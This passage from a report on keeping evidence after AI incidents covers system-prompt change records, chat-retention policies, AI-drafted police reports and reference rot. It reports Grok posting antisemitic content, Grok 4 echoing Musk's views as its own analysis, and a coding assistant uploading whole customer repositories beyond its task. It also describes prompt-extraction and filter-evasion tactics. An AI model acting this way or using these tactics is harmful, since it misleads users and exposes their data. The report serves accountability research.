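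xAI did not publish the wording or name the person responsible. It promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history, so that the public could review every change, according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. The first files were up by 16 May, when a Chinese developer's post, *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, reproduced them. By then the faulty replies had stopped, so the public history began too late to show the edit that had prompted it. Outsiders could read the replies on X, but they had only xAI's word for the cause. Grok did give users a supposed wording of the instruction, but models can make such things up.

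### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could consult a public repository, and it contained an obvious possible cause. *Grok is Made Nazi*, a blog post from that week, quotes an NBC News report that xAI had, within the past day, added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison's best guess on 10 July was that this line and a neighbouring one about media bias had caused the posts.

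xAI's own explanation, late on 11 July, blamed different text. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code that feeds the bot, and the update brought back a set of old instructions. xAI tested the effect of individual lines and identified three as the main culprits. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the first line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. If xAI was right about the cause, its repository had led people to the wrong lines.

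Nobody outside xAI could check whether the old instructions caused the posts. After the posts, the company removed the line permitting politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found it still in Grok 4's, so the removal does not settle whether the line mattered. xAI also maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying model. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt alone, because a small edit does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, and the model may also have been unusually easy to trigger. To find out, an investigator would need the July model and its full input, and would have to test the model with and without the three lines, then repeat the test on other models.

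xAI deleted some of the posts, removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system. It also paused the bot's replies on the evening of 8 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said the faulty update was live for 16 hours, which would mean it ended at about 3 PM. An investigator would want to know what was running between then and the pause. A European order to retain records about Grok, covered in a later section, came only afterwards.

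The July incident also shows that saving each version of the prompt file isn't enough. The instructions that xAI blamed came in through other code, so xAI would have needed to log the assembled context to catch them.

### What companies publish in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that only two of the nine AI companies it grades, Anthropic and xAI, publish the system prompts of their deployed models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral do not, except for some coding tools. OpenAI, for example, publishes its instructions for Codex.

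xAI's place on the list is mostly historical. On GitHub, where the company now goes by SpaceXAI, the prompt repository shows its last update on 18 November 2025, although the company was still updating other repositories in September 2026. (The Future of Life Institute gives December 2025.) When xAI announced the repository, the researcher Renée DiResta wondered whether it would turn out to be "transparency theater that ends quickly". It lasted long enough to be useful for some events in 2025, but it won't help much with a harm in late 2026.

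Anthropic keeps a much better archive, with dated prompts for its chat apps going back to July 2024. It keeps the old versions when it publishes new ones. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes turning these pages into a history that anyone can compare line by line. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for instance, Anthropic dropped some rules meant to discourage dependence on Claude, including one against inviting people to keep talking. A family who thought the chatbot had drawn a relative into endless conversations would have an obvious reason to suspect this edit. But Anthropic changed the model at the same time, so comparing the prompts could not establish which change was responsible.

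Sometimes the system prompt changes while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of the model's system prompt page, has a prompt dated 24 July, and the Indonesian edition has one dated 9 November. Under the November prompt, Claude must not state a dose of a child's over-the-counter medicine from memory if it cannot search for the label. If a child received a wrong dose, an investigator would want to know whether that rule was in force that day and whether the parent had web search turned on.

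Anthropic's archive contains only part of the answer. *System prompts* explains that Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The archive also leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, and Willison found that it omits the tool descriptions the model receives, which affect when and how it uses the tools. If the parent had search turned on, the public record does not contain the prompt that Claude received.

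### Why the published text may not be the one in use

In many systems, the prompt varies between conversations. The files that xAI released in May 2025 were templates, with passages that the software included only if search or memory was on. In 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An investigator needs both the template and the values that filled it in for a particular conversation.

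Companies also run experiments in which some users get a new prompt and the rest keep the old one. The published version may be the one most users had or the one that performed better. An investigator can't tell which prompt a given user received unless the company recorded the assignment.

Published prompts can also lag behind the ones in use. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI said the July update was live for 16 hours, so it could have been removed before anyone posted a copy. Even automatic publication would have been incomplete unless it also covered text added by other code.

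### How far to trust a leaked prompt

For most companies, outsiders rely on collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which contains prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. People usually get these by asking the model to print its instructions, but the output may be made up. When Willison extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, he checked for this by asking in several ways, and he got the same text each time. That is fairly good evidence that the prompt was real, since an invented one would probably vary.

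A model may give the same answer each time it is asked for its system prompt and still be reproducing the wrong document. Someone obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, but Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. This problem is likely to get worse as more leaks go online and more models can search. Capturing the text on its way to the model, as Willison did with Claude Code, is safer because it doesn't rely on the model to reproduce the prompt, though it misses anything the provider adds on its own servers.

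A leaked prompt with a date, a full transcript and a second independent copy gives a lawyer or regulator good grounds to ask for the original, but it is weak proof of what another user's model received a week earlier. An article in Tech Policy Press warns against confusing written instructions with a system's actual performance. An investigator could make the same mistake with an authentic prompt by assuming that the model followed a rule because the prompt contained it, so the outputs need to be preserved as well.

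### A change record for one edit

A company could avoid most of this guesswork by recording seven fields for each edit. One of xAI's better-documented edits illustrates what they would contain. On 15 July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Elon Musk or the company had said and aligned itself with that. xAI added a line to the prompt to stop this.

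| Field | What xAI made public about this edit | Question it answers after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | The previous prompt, which had no such line | Did the earlier instructions allow the behaviour? |
| New text | A line requiring "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok | What instructions did the model have? |
| Author | Unknown, since whoever posted the public copy need not have written the line | Who can explain what the edit was for? |
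| Approver | Unknown | Did anyone review it, or did someone bypass review, as in May? |
| Time | 15 July for the public copy, unknown for the live service | Was the edit in force when the harm occurred? |
| Share of users | Unknown | Could this user have received it? |
| Reason | The searches for Musk's opinions | What did the company already know was wrong? |

Suppose a user complains that on the afternoon of 15 July, Grok passed off Musk's opinion as its own analysis. The public date of the prompt edit doesn't show whether the edit was live by then. If it went live that evening, Grok was still using the old prompt, and the next question is how long xAI had known about the problem. If it went live that morning, the fix failed for this user, and the investigator should look at the model or the other text it received.

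It can matter a great deal who wrote an edit. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai case in which a court sentenced two developers to prison for writing and modifying prompts to get around the ethical constraints on an AI companion app. Without a reliable author field, a company might blame a junior employee for an instruction that a manager wrote, or be unable to tell who wrote it.

When an edit reaches only a share of users, statistics are a poor substitute for a record of which prompt each user received. For example, a new prompt might go to 10% of users and produce a certain harmful answer in 2% of relevant conversations, while the old prompt produces it in 0.1%. Among 100,000 such conversations, the new prompt yields 200 harmful answers and the old one 90, so there is about a 69% chance that a person who received the harmful answer had the new prompt. Although the edit made the answer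 twenty times as likely, there is still a chance of nearly one in three that it had nothing to do with this person's case. The company can avoid relying on such estimates by logging each answer with the number of the change record in force.

For the July failure, the "new text" field would have to include whatever the code added to the prompt. The simplest way to capture this is to save a sample of assembled contexts before and after each software update and compare them automatically. If new instructions appear without a matching change record, someone should investigate before users find them.

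### Keeping a record without publishing it

Companies object that publishing prompts helps attackers write messages that get around the instructions and lets competitors copy the product's design. Lin and colleagues accept that these reasons partly justify secrecy. The objection is weaker for the big chatbots, since their prompts leak anyway and Anthropic publishes much of its own. It may be stronger for a bank whose prompt describes its fraud checks.

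But that objection applies to publishing the record, and an investigator mainly needs the company to keep it. Storage is not an obstacle, since a long prompt of 5,000 words takes up about 30 kilobytes, and saving a new version every day for ten years would take about 110 megabytes. The company could keep the record private and give the relevant versions to a regulator or a court under confidentiality rules.

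Lin and colleagues found at least one instruction that worked against users' interests in roughly 40% of the products they reviewed. They propose that independent auditors review prompts confidentially before release and certify the ones that meet a standard. But a certificate covers only one version of a prompt, and the company can change the prompt the next day. Auditors would also need continuing access to the change records and some assurance that the company had not altered them (a later section explains how hashed logs can help).

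If the record is private, an injured person still has to rely on the company to disclose it, or on someone who can compel the company to do so. A company could reduce that dependence by publishing the time of each edit and a general reason for it, while withholding the wording. This would also work for filters, where secrecy is easier to justify because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a filter can evade it. A user who got a dangerous answer on Tuesday would at least know that the company had changed something on Monday, and could ask for the record before anyone deleted it.

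## Deleted conversations, drafts and recordings

Investigators need the conversation itself to find out what the user asked and what the model answered, because even a perfect change record doesn't contain this information. Whether the conversation still exists usually depends on a deletion schedule the company set long before the incident, or on whether the user deleted it.

### After a conversation ends

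Consumer chatbot companies keep ordinary chats for quite a long time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep saved chats until the user deletes them (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, November 2026 version; Anthropic, *How long do you store my data?*, July 2026 version; xAI, consumer FAQs for Grok, 2025). Google's Gemini chats expire after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated 29 June 2026).

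| Company and product | Saved chats | After the user deletes them | Temporary or private chats | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Whatever security or the law requires, and chats it has already separated from the account |
| Anthropic, Claude | Until deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (stated for business plans) | Flagged chats for up to 2 years, and their risk scores for up to 7 |
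| Google, Gemini | 18 months by default | Google's general deletion schedule | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years |
| xAI, Grok | Until deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Whatever safety, security or the law requires |

The xAI row is based mostly on a page from May 2025. But ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a matching deletion clause from xAI's privacy policy of 5 May 2026 in its record *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*.

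The 30-day figures in the table are maximums. A company could erase a deleted chat after two days and still keep its promise, so anyone who wants the chat may have less than a month to ask for it.

The user decides when that period starts, and the user may not be the person who needs the evidence. Someone planning an attack can delete the chats beforehand. A teenager who uses temporary chats leaves nothing in the account for a parent to find, and Google normally keeps its own copy of a temporary Gemini chat for only three days. A chat can also remain after a file it discusses has expired. In ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces, some files not saved to the library can expire after 48 hours, so an investigator might find a model's opinion of an X-ray but not the X-ray itself.

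Companies keep some records longer for their own purposes. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company can keep the text for two years and the classification score for seven. An investigator in the fourth year could learn that the system had flagged the chat, but could not read the text. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years, but those are hard to match to a particular person.

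Feedback is an exception. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years, and Google keeps feedback and the related conversation for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. A user who receives an alarming answer can therefore make the company keep its copy much longer by rating the answer, although few people would think of rating as a way to preserve evidence. Saving a copy of the whole conversation is safer because it doesn't depend on the company finding its copy later.

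Businesses that build their own products on a model usually have a shorter default retention period. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, apart from flagged content and a few other exceptions, according to the June 2026 version of its *How long do you store my organization's data?* The *Enterprise FAQs* from SpaceXSI, xAI's newer name, give the same period for business customers. A clinic that relies on its provider's logs may therefore have fewer records than a patient who asked the same question in an ordinary ChatGPT account.

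### Contracts for storing nothing

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps no prompts or responses from business customers with a zero-retention agreement once it has processed a request. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception. The customer can still keep its own logs. But if the customer is a bank and a client accuses it of giving bad advice, the only complete record is the bank's own log, if it kept one, and the bank has the most to lose from it.

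In 2026 Anthropic tried to move its most capable models away from zero retention. Starting on 9 June, it required customers of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect the pattern. The logs would also have served accountability to injured people, although that wasn't the purpose of the requirement.

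Anthropic expected its data-logging requirement to be unpopular. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company thought the requirement would pose real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays with the customer, or is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

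Anthropic then relaxed the retention requirement for some customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally. The headline overstates the change, because the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default minimum and lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention only for a limited time. Anthropic intends to move these customers to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

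The episode suggests that a provider acting alone will struggle to keep logs for longer, because large customers object and the people who might later need the logs have no part in the decision.

### How much a retention period saves

A short calculation shows roughly how much it matters whether logs are kept for 30 days or two years. Let R be the retention period and m the average delay between the harm and the first request to preserve the records. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. If the conversation and the harm happen on the same day, the share of logs that still exist when the request arrives is 1 − e^(−R/m).

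With an average delay of 180 days, a 30-day period gives 1 − e^(−30/180), or about 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other periods and average delays.

| Retention period | Average delay of 60 days | Average delay of 180 days | Average delay of 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 30 days | 39% | 15% | 8% |
| Six months | 95% | 64% | 39% |
| Two years | Nearly 100% | 98% | 86% |

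In the middle column, extending retention from 30 days to six months saves the conversations needed in nearly half of all cases. Extending it to two years saves them in about another third, but the company then holds four times as many conversations as at six months, almost all of them unrelated to any incident.

The distribution is an assumption, since no one seems to have measured these delays for AI incidents. It probably overstates how many logs short retention periods save, because a bereaved family seldom writes to an AI company in the first fortnight. If nobody asks during the first 14 days and the average delay stays at 180 days, a 30-day period saves about 9% of the logs instead of 15%. The conversation may also come well before the harm. If the logs are already 20 days old when the harm occurs, only 10 days remain before deletion, and the share saved under the original assumption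 falls to about 5%.

The retention period for chats in a consumer account starts only when someone deletes them, so the formula applies mainly to API logs, temporary chats and deleted chats. The formula also doesn't account for legal holds that start for some other reason, such as the preservation order in the New York Times case, which OpenAI had to explain to its users.

### Police reports without a first draft

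Software can also produce a record and delete it within an hour. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police departments, makes Draft One, a tool that writes police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate, and typically pastes it into the department's records system.

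The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. The EFF found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and that Draft One didn't store later versions. An Axon product manager had said at a public roundtable that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

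A missing draft can matter a great deal in a criminal case. EFF gives the example of a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening. If the report has him agreeing to an accusation, the draft could help show whether the software misinterpreted the audio or the officer added the admission. In its review of the year, EFF also pointed out that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and this would be hard to disprove.

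Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The comparison is partly reasonable, but in Draft One a company's software writes the first draft, and the officer's edits are the only sign that anyone checked it. The camera audio usually survives, so a lawyer can find out whether the report is wrong. Running the audio through Draft One again won't reliably show whether the officer or the software made the error, because the software may write something different the second time.

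Departments also had trouble identifying reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the product's name. Axon kept track of which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

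California responded with SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*. The law requires a police department to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 524*). The department must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the report. The report must name the AI program and carry the officer's signature. Utah passed a weaker law. EFF describes it as requiring a disclaimer and certification that the officer checked the report, with no mention of drafts.

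Axon has since built a setting that retains the original draft, which it had said it didn't want. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the setting, which was announced for December 2025. It is available only in the United States and is off by default, so a department in another state that never turns it on will keep losing its drafts. The guide also describes a report that lists Draft One's use across a department.

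Even with the setting on, the saved draft may not show which claims came from the officer and which from the software. Before generating a draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the narrative. Axon does not store those details, though its audit trail records that the officer supplied some. If an officer types that the suspect raised a fist, which the camera's microphone could not have picked up, the claim will appear in the saved draft under an "AI-generated" label. A defence lawyer might conclude that the software invented it, and an officer who had lied could encourage that conclusion. SB 524 defines the first draft as the text produced solely by AI and doesn't mention details the officer adds. The audit trail it requires doesn't include the model version either.

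Careless settings can still cause drafts to be lost. Administrators can have Axon delete a draft when the footage behind it expires. If the department keeps its reports longer than its footage, the draft will be deleted before the report, and Axon's guide warns against using the setting in that case. The software also deletes the entire original draft if the department redacts a narrative while sealing part of a record, unless someone has downloaded the draft first. Axon plans to add an audit entry for each deletion, which would still let a court see that a draft had existed.

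### Medical notes without a recording

With Draft One, the recording survives but the first draft may not. Some medical software has instead kept the transcript and erased the recording. Nabla built a tool on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe and summarise patients' visits. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", according to *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an October 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News. By then, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

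Whisper sometimes transcribed things that nobody had said. Fortune (2024) mentions a study in which computer scientists found 187 such inventions in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or about one in every 70 snippets. Others reported far more, including a developer who found them in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. These figures came from different recordings and counting methods, and none of them measures the error rate of Nabla's tool, which the company had adapted to medical language. Speech recognition has also improved since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what a patient would encounter now.

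A lower error rate does not help the patient whose note is wrong, though. If she told her doctor that she takes a drug twice a week and the note records twice a day, the recording would settle the matter. Without it, she has only her memory against a typed document that the doctor may have approved. An investigator also can't run the recording through the software again to test whether it tends to make this kind of mistake.

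Storage costs are too low to explain the deletion. A 15-minute visit recorded at 32 kilobits per second takes up 3.6 megabytes, so all 7 million visits, if they were that long, would need about 25 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte, that would cost roughly $500 a month. Nabla's stated reason is more serious, since a recording of someone describing their symptoms is highly sensitive. A sensible compromise would be to keep the audio until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had some weeks to read it. The audio would then be available to check errors the patient notices on reading, but not an invented allergy that nobody notices until it affects treatment two years later.

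### When the company has the chats and won't share them

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusion that she was plotting against him. The estate had extracts from some of his chats because he had posted videos of them, but its complaint alleged that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history.

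When the suit was filed, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the complaint, but its statement did not address the allegation about the chats. A reasonable argument for refusing an informal request of this kind is that the account belonged to Soelberg, not Adams, and a company that gave users' conversations to anyone with a sympathetic story would soon be giving them to stalkers and estranged relatives. A court can decide what is relevant and restrict who sees it. OpenAI also refused British Columbia's request for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, which was harder to justify on those grounds because the request came from a government.

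The extracts are a poor substitute for the full chat history. Soelberg chose them while, according to the estate, he was delusional. They may leave out replies that contradicted him or urged him to get help, and they may also leave out the most harmful exchanges. The full history could help either side, which is one reason to distrust any selection from it, including one made by a company.

A family can't tell whether a company is withholding a conversation or has deleted it. A court can order the company to hand over a withheld conversation, but not a deleted one. A company that won't share a conversation could still confirm in writing that it exists, give the dates and number of messages, and promise to keep it until a court has ruled. It could also provide a hash of the file, so that any later cuts could be detected. None of this would reveal what the user wrote.

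### The case for deleting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts, crimes and thoughts of suicide. Almost none of these conversations will be followed by an incident. If one in a million leads to a legal claim, a company that keeps everything for two years stores 999,999 irrelevant conversations for each useful one. Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a definite purpose. The possibility of a future incident is a weak justification for keeping everyone's private conversations.

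Data that a company keeps can leak even without a sophisticated attack. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's share button had created web pages that search engines could find, seemingly without users' knowledge. Some of the transcripts appeared in Google's search results. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher found the company's coding assistant uploading customers' entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Such repositories can contain passwords, and deleting the uploaded data doesn't make a leaked password secret again.

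The most important objection to keeping these records may be that it discourages people from speaking openly. People have a reason to keep quiet if they know that a record will last for years and that the police, or lawyers for an employer or spouse, might obtain it. Those with the strongest reason are often those who most need to ask, such as a woman planning to leave a violent husband or a man frightened by his own thoughts. A country's next government may also want the records for purposes nobody considered when deciding to keep them. Deletion protects against all these risks without requiring anyone to trust the company's future owners.

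Those owners can change quickly. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, was once valued at more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. State attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data will move to the buyer with the service, so a different company will hold users' conversations.

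Character.AI says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. This is clearly right for privacy, but it complicates preserving evidence, because the company's best-known lawsuits concerned minors. A legal hold should protect the records in any case that has already begun. But a family that hasn't yet connected a child's breakdown with the chatbot may later need records that will remain with a company that has no money and no business. Someone will have to decide what to do with those records.

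Deleting data as a remedy can cause the same problem. After the uploads became public, SpaceXAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that all the user data the company had received before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Customers could reasonably want that, but the uploaded files were also the best record of whose passwords had been exposed. Axios noted that it was unclear how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had looked at it, or how a customer could verify the deletion. SpaceXAI could have told each customer what data it held on them before deleting it.

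### Ways to keep less, or keep it more safely

The usual reply to the privacy case is to keep only the risky conversations for longer, as Anthropic already does with chats its systems flag. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the conversations that will lead to harm, and a company keeps those for two years and the rest for 30 days. If the logs are needed after an average of 180 days, about 82% of the useful ones would still exist, nearly as many as if the company had kept everything for two years. If the classifier also flags 1% of harmless conversations, the company would keep only a small fraction of its users' chats for the longer period.

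The result depends heavily on the classifier. If it catches only 30% of the harmful conversations, the share saved falls to about 40%. When a safety system fails to detect that a user is in danger, it also doesn't flag the conversation, so the company deletes the evidence of that failure first. Choosing which records to keep by type of use avoids this problem. SB 524 covers every AI-written police report, whether or not it looked suspicious. This works well for products with one purpose, such as Draft One or a medical transcription tool. It is much harder for a general chatbot, where a question about a child's fever may come between a recipe and a piece of homework.

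Sealed storage means encrypting the logs so that the company holding them can't read them. OpenAI's planned option does this with keys that the customer controls, which would protect the content from OpenAI's staff and from anyone who broke into its servers. But a customer facing a lawsuit could destroy the key, which would have the same effect as deleting the logs. Splitting the key between the customer and an independent party would be better for accountability, so that opening the records takes both of them or a court order. The exception for court orders would still worry the woman planning to leave her husband, but she would have less to fear from a bankruptcy sale, because the buyer couldn't open the files.

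Replacing a user's name with a pseudonym, such as a code, doesn't always hide who they are, because a conversation about someone's job, illness and daughter's school can identify them without a name. If the company destroys the link between code and account, as it may when it de-identifies chats, an injured person may also be unable to find their own record. The company could give the user a receipt number for each conversation, so that they could claim the record later without that link. If the user died, their family would have to find the number.

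Under Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, staff by default can't read the conversations it retains for business customers who previously had zero retention. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. These controls protect well against curious employees but less well against a court order or a new owner, and they evidently didn't satisfy the banks and law firms that stayed away.

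A company could also keep the default retention period short and let users extend it. A button beside each answer could save the conversation for two years, together with the model version, the assembled context and any attached files. The company would keep extra data only about people who had asked it to, which meets most of the privacy objections. This would help a patient who suspects that an answer harmed her. It would not help someone in Adams's position, because only her son could have saved the conversations.

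## Decaying citations and what web archives can save

An outsider without a company's records, such as Suzanne Adams's estate, has to work from the public web. The starting point may be a news story, a company's safety policy, a post on X or a link to a shared chat. Any of these can vanish (link rot) or change (content drift) before anyone saves it. Researchers call the two problems together reference rot, and have measured it in court opinions, scientific papers and the web at large.

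### How many links go bad

A court opinion should let readers check its sources, so law librarians were among the first to worry about decaying citations. In *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation* (2013), Liebler and Liebert counted the web links in US Supreme Court opinions that no longer worked. In 2014 Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig published what Liebler has called a more comprehensive study. Their assistants also checked whether each link that seemed to work still led to the material the footnote had cited.

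*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) extracted more than a million links to ordinary web pages from 3.5 million scientific articles. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) revisited the same links to see how much the pages had changed. The broadest samples are in Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), drawn mostly from a public collection of crawled pages, and Old Dominion University's *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), drawn from the Internet Archive. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) fetched pages that AI systems had cited as sources about three years earlier.

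| Study | What the researchers checked | What they counted as lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liebler and Liebert | Links in Supreme Court opinions, 1996–2010 | Links that no longer worked | 29% |
| Zittrain, Albert and Lessig | 555 links in Supreme Court opinions, and samples from three Harvard law journals | Links that no longer led to the cited material | 50% for the Court, about 70% for the journals |
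| Klein and colleagues | Articles with web links, 1997–2012 | Articles with a dead link, or a link with no archived copy from around the publication date | 7 in 10 |
| Jones and colleagues | 241,091 of the same links, in August 2015 | Pages whose text had changed since publication | 76% |
| Pew Research Center | Just under 1 million pages that existed in 2013–2023 | Pages that returned a definite error in October 2023 | 25% overall, 38% for 2013 |
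| Old Dominion University | 27.3 million addresses first archived in 1996–2021 | Addresses with no working page in 2023 | 65% |
| Zhang | 4,795 pages cited in AI answers, in October 2026 | Pages that were dead, or replaced by an error page or placeholder | 16% |

The results differ so much mainly because the researchers defined loss differently. Pew counted a page as lost only if it returned one of nine clear error codes, so it missed every page whose content had changed. Old Dominion counted any failure, and some of its addresses date from 1996. Old Dominion's best-known figure, a median lifespan of 2.3 years, is easy to misread because it covers only pages that had stopped working by 2023. Among these, home pages lasted a median of 8.8 years and pages deeper in a site only 1.3. Nearly everything an AI investigator would cite, such as a news story or a policy document, is a deeper page.

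Klein and colleagues' figure mostly measures missing archive copies. They counted an article as failing if any of its links was dead, or if no archive had captured the linked page within 14 days of the article's publication. Of the 7,836 papers from 2004 in their arXiv sample that had such links, 4,981 failed, and all but 35 of those had at least one link without a timely copy. The test is harsh for an ordinary reader, who may find that the link still works, but it is right for an investigator, who can tell little from a page that loads today about what it contained on the day that matters.

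Jones and colleagues tested whether the cited pages had changed. For each link, they searched 19 web archives for the last capture before the article appeared and the first one after it. If the text of the two captures matched on four measures, they assumed that the article's author had seen the same text. About 30% of the links passed, and the researchers compared those captures with the live pages. They counted even a small edit as a change. By a looser standard, some 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 were still much the same three years later. But pages that hadn't changed around publication probably change more slowly in general, so the pages they couldn't test may have drifted further. For 18% of the links, they found neither a live page nor a capture they could trust.

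### Why a changed page is worse than a missing one

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, as The New Atlantis (2011) recounts. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito cited a web page about a game that let players re-enact school shootings. The page later disappeared, and someone else took over the address. The New York Times' *In Supreme Court Opinions, Web Links to Nowhere* quotes the message that readers of the opinion then found there, which began "Aren't you glad you didn't cite to this Web page?"

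The new owner was open about the change. A games company or a campaign group could have bought the address and put up a plausible article about video games, and readers would have taken it for Alito's source. Jones and colleagues point out that an error message is unambiguous, whereas someone who lands on a changed page has no way of knowing that it has changed. If a link to an AI company's safety policy is dead, an investigator will ask for a copy, but if the page loads without a promise it used to contain, the investigator may conclude that the company never made the promise.

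Software can make the opposite mistake of counting a missing page as available. Many link checkers treat status code 200, which a web server sends to report success, as proof that the page is there. Zhang's cited pages came from ExpertQA, a dataset in which experts had judged whether the sources supported the AI's claims. A language model compared each claim with the passage saved in 2023 and with the current page. Of the sources that had supported their claim and still returned a 200, 21.9% no longer appeared to support it. Most of these responses were captchas, block notices, empty frames or error messages. When Zhang excluded such responses, the figure fell to 5.8%.

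An automated check can therefore wrongly report that a publisher rewrote an article when the publisher only blocked the software from reading it. The 5.8% isn't comparable with Jones and colleagues' 76%, because Zhang asked only whether the page still backed a particular claim. The 5.8% figure also relies on a language model to judge each page. Zhang could check only 40.5% of the claim-source pairs against a live page, since many of the other sites were dead or blocked the software.

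### The public record about AI

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly public documents about AI decay, so we have to rely on studies of web pages in general. Pew found that about one in five pages from 2021 were gone two years later. Incident databases such as the OECD's monitor depend on news stories. If those disappeared at the same rate, an incident known from a single story would have a 20% chance of losing its only source within two years. With three stories, the chance of losing them all would be below 1% if the losses were independent, but they often aren't, because newspapers with the same owner print the same text and may reorganise their websites at the same time. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, avoids most of this problem by storing the text of each report along with the link.

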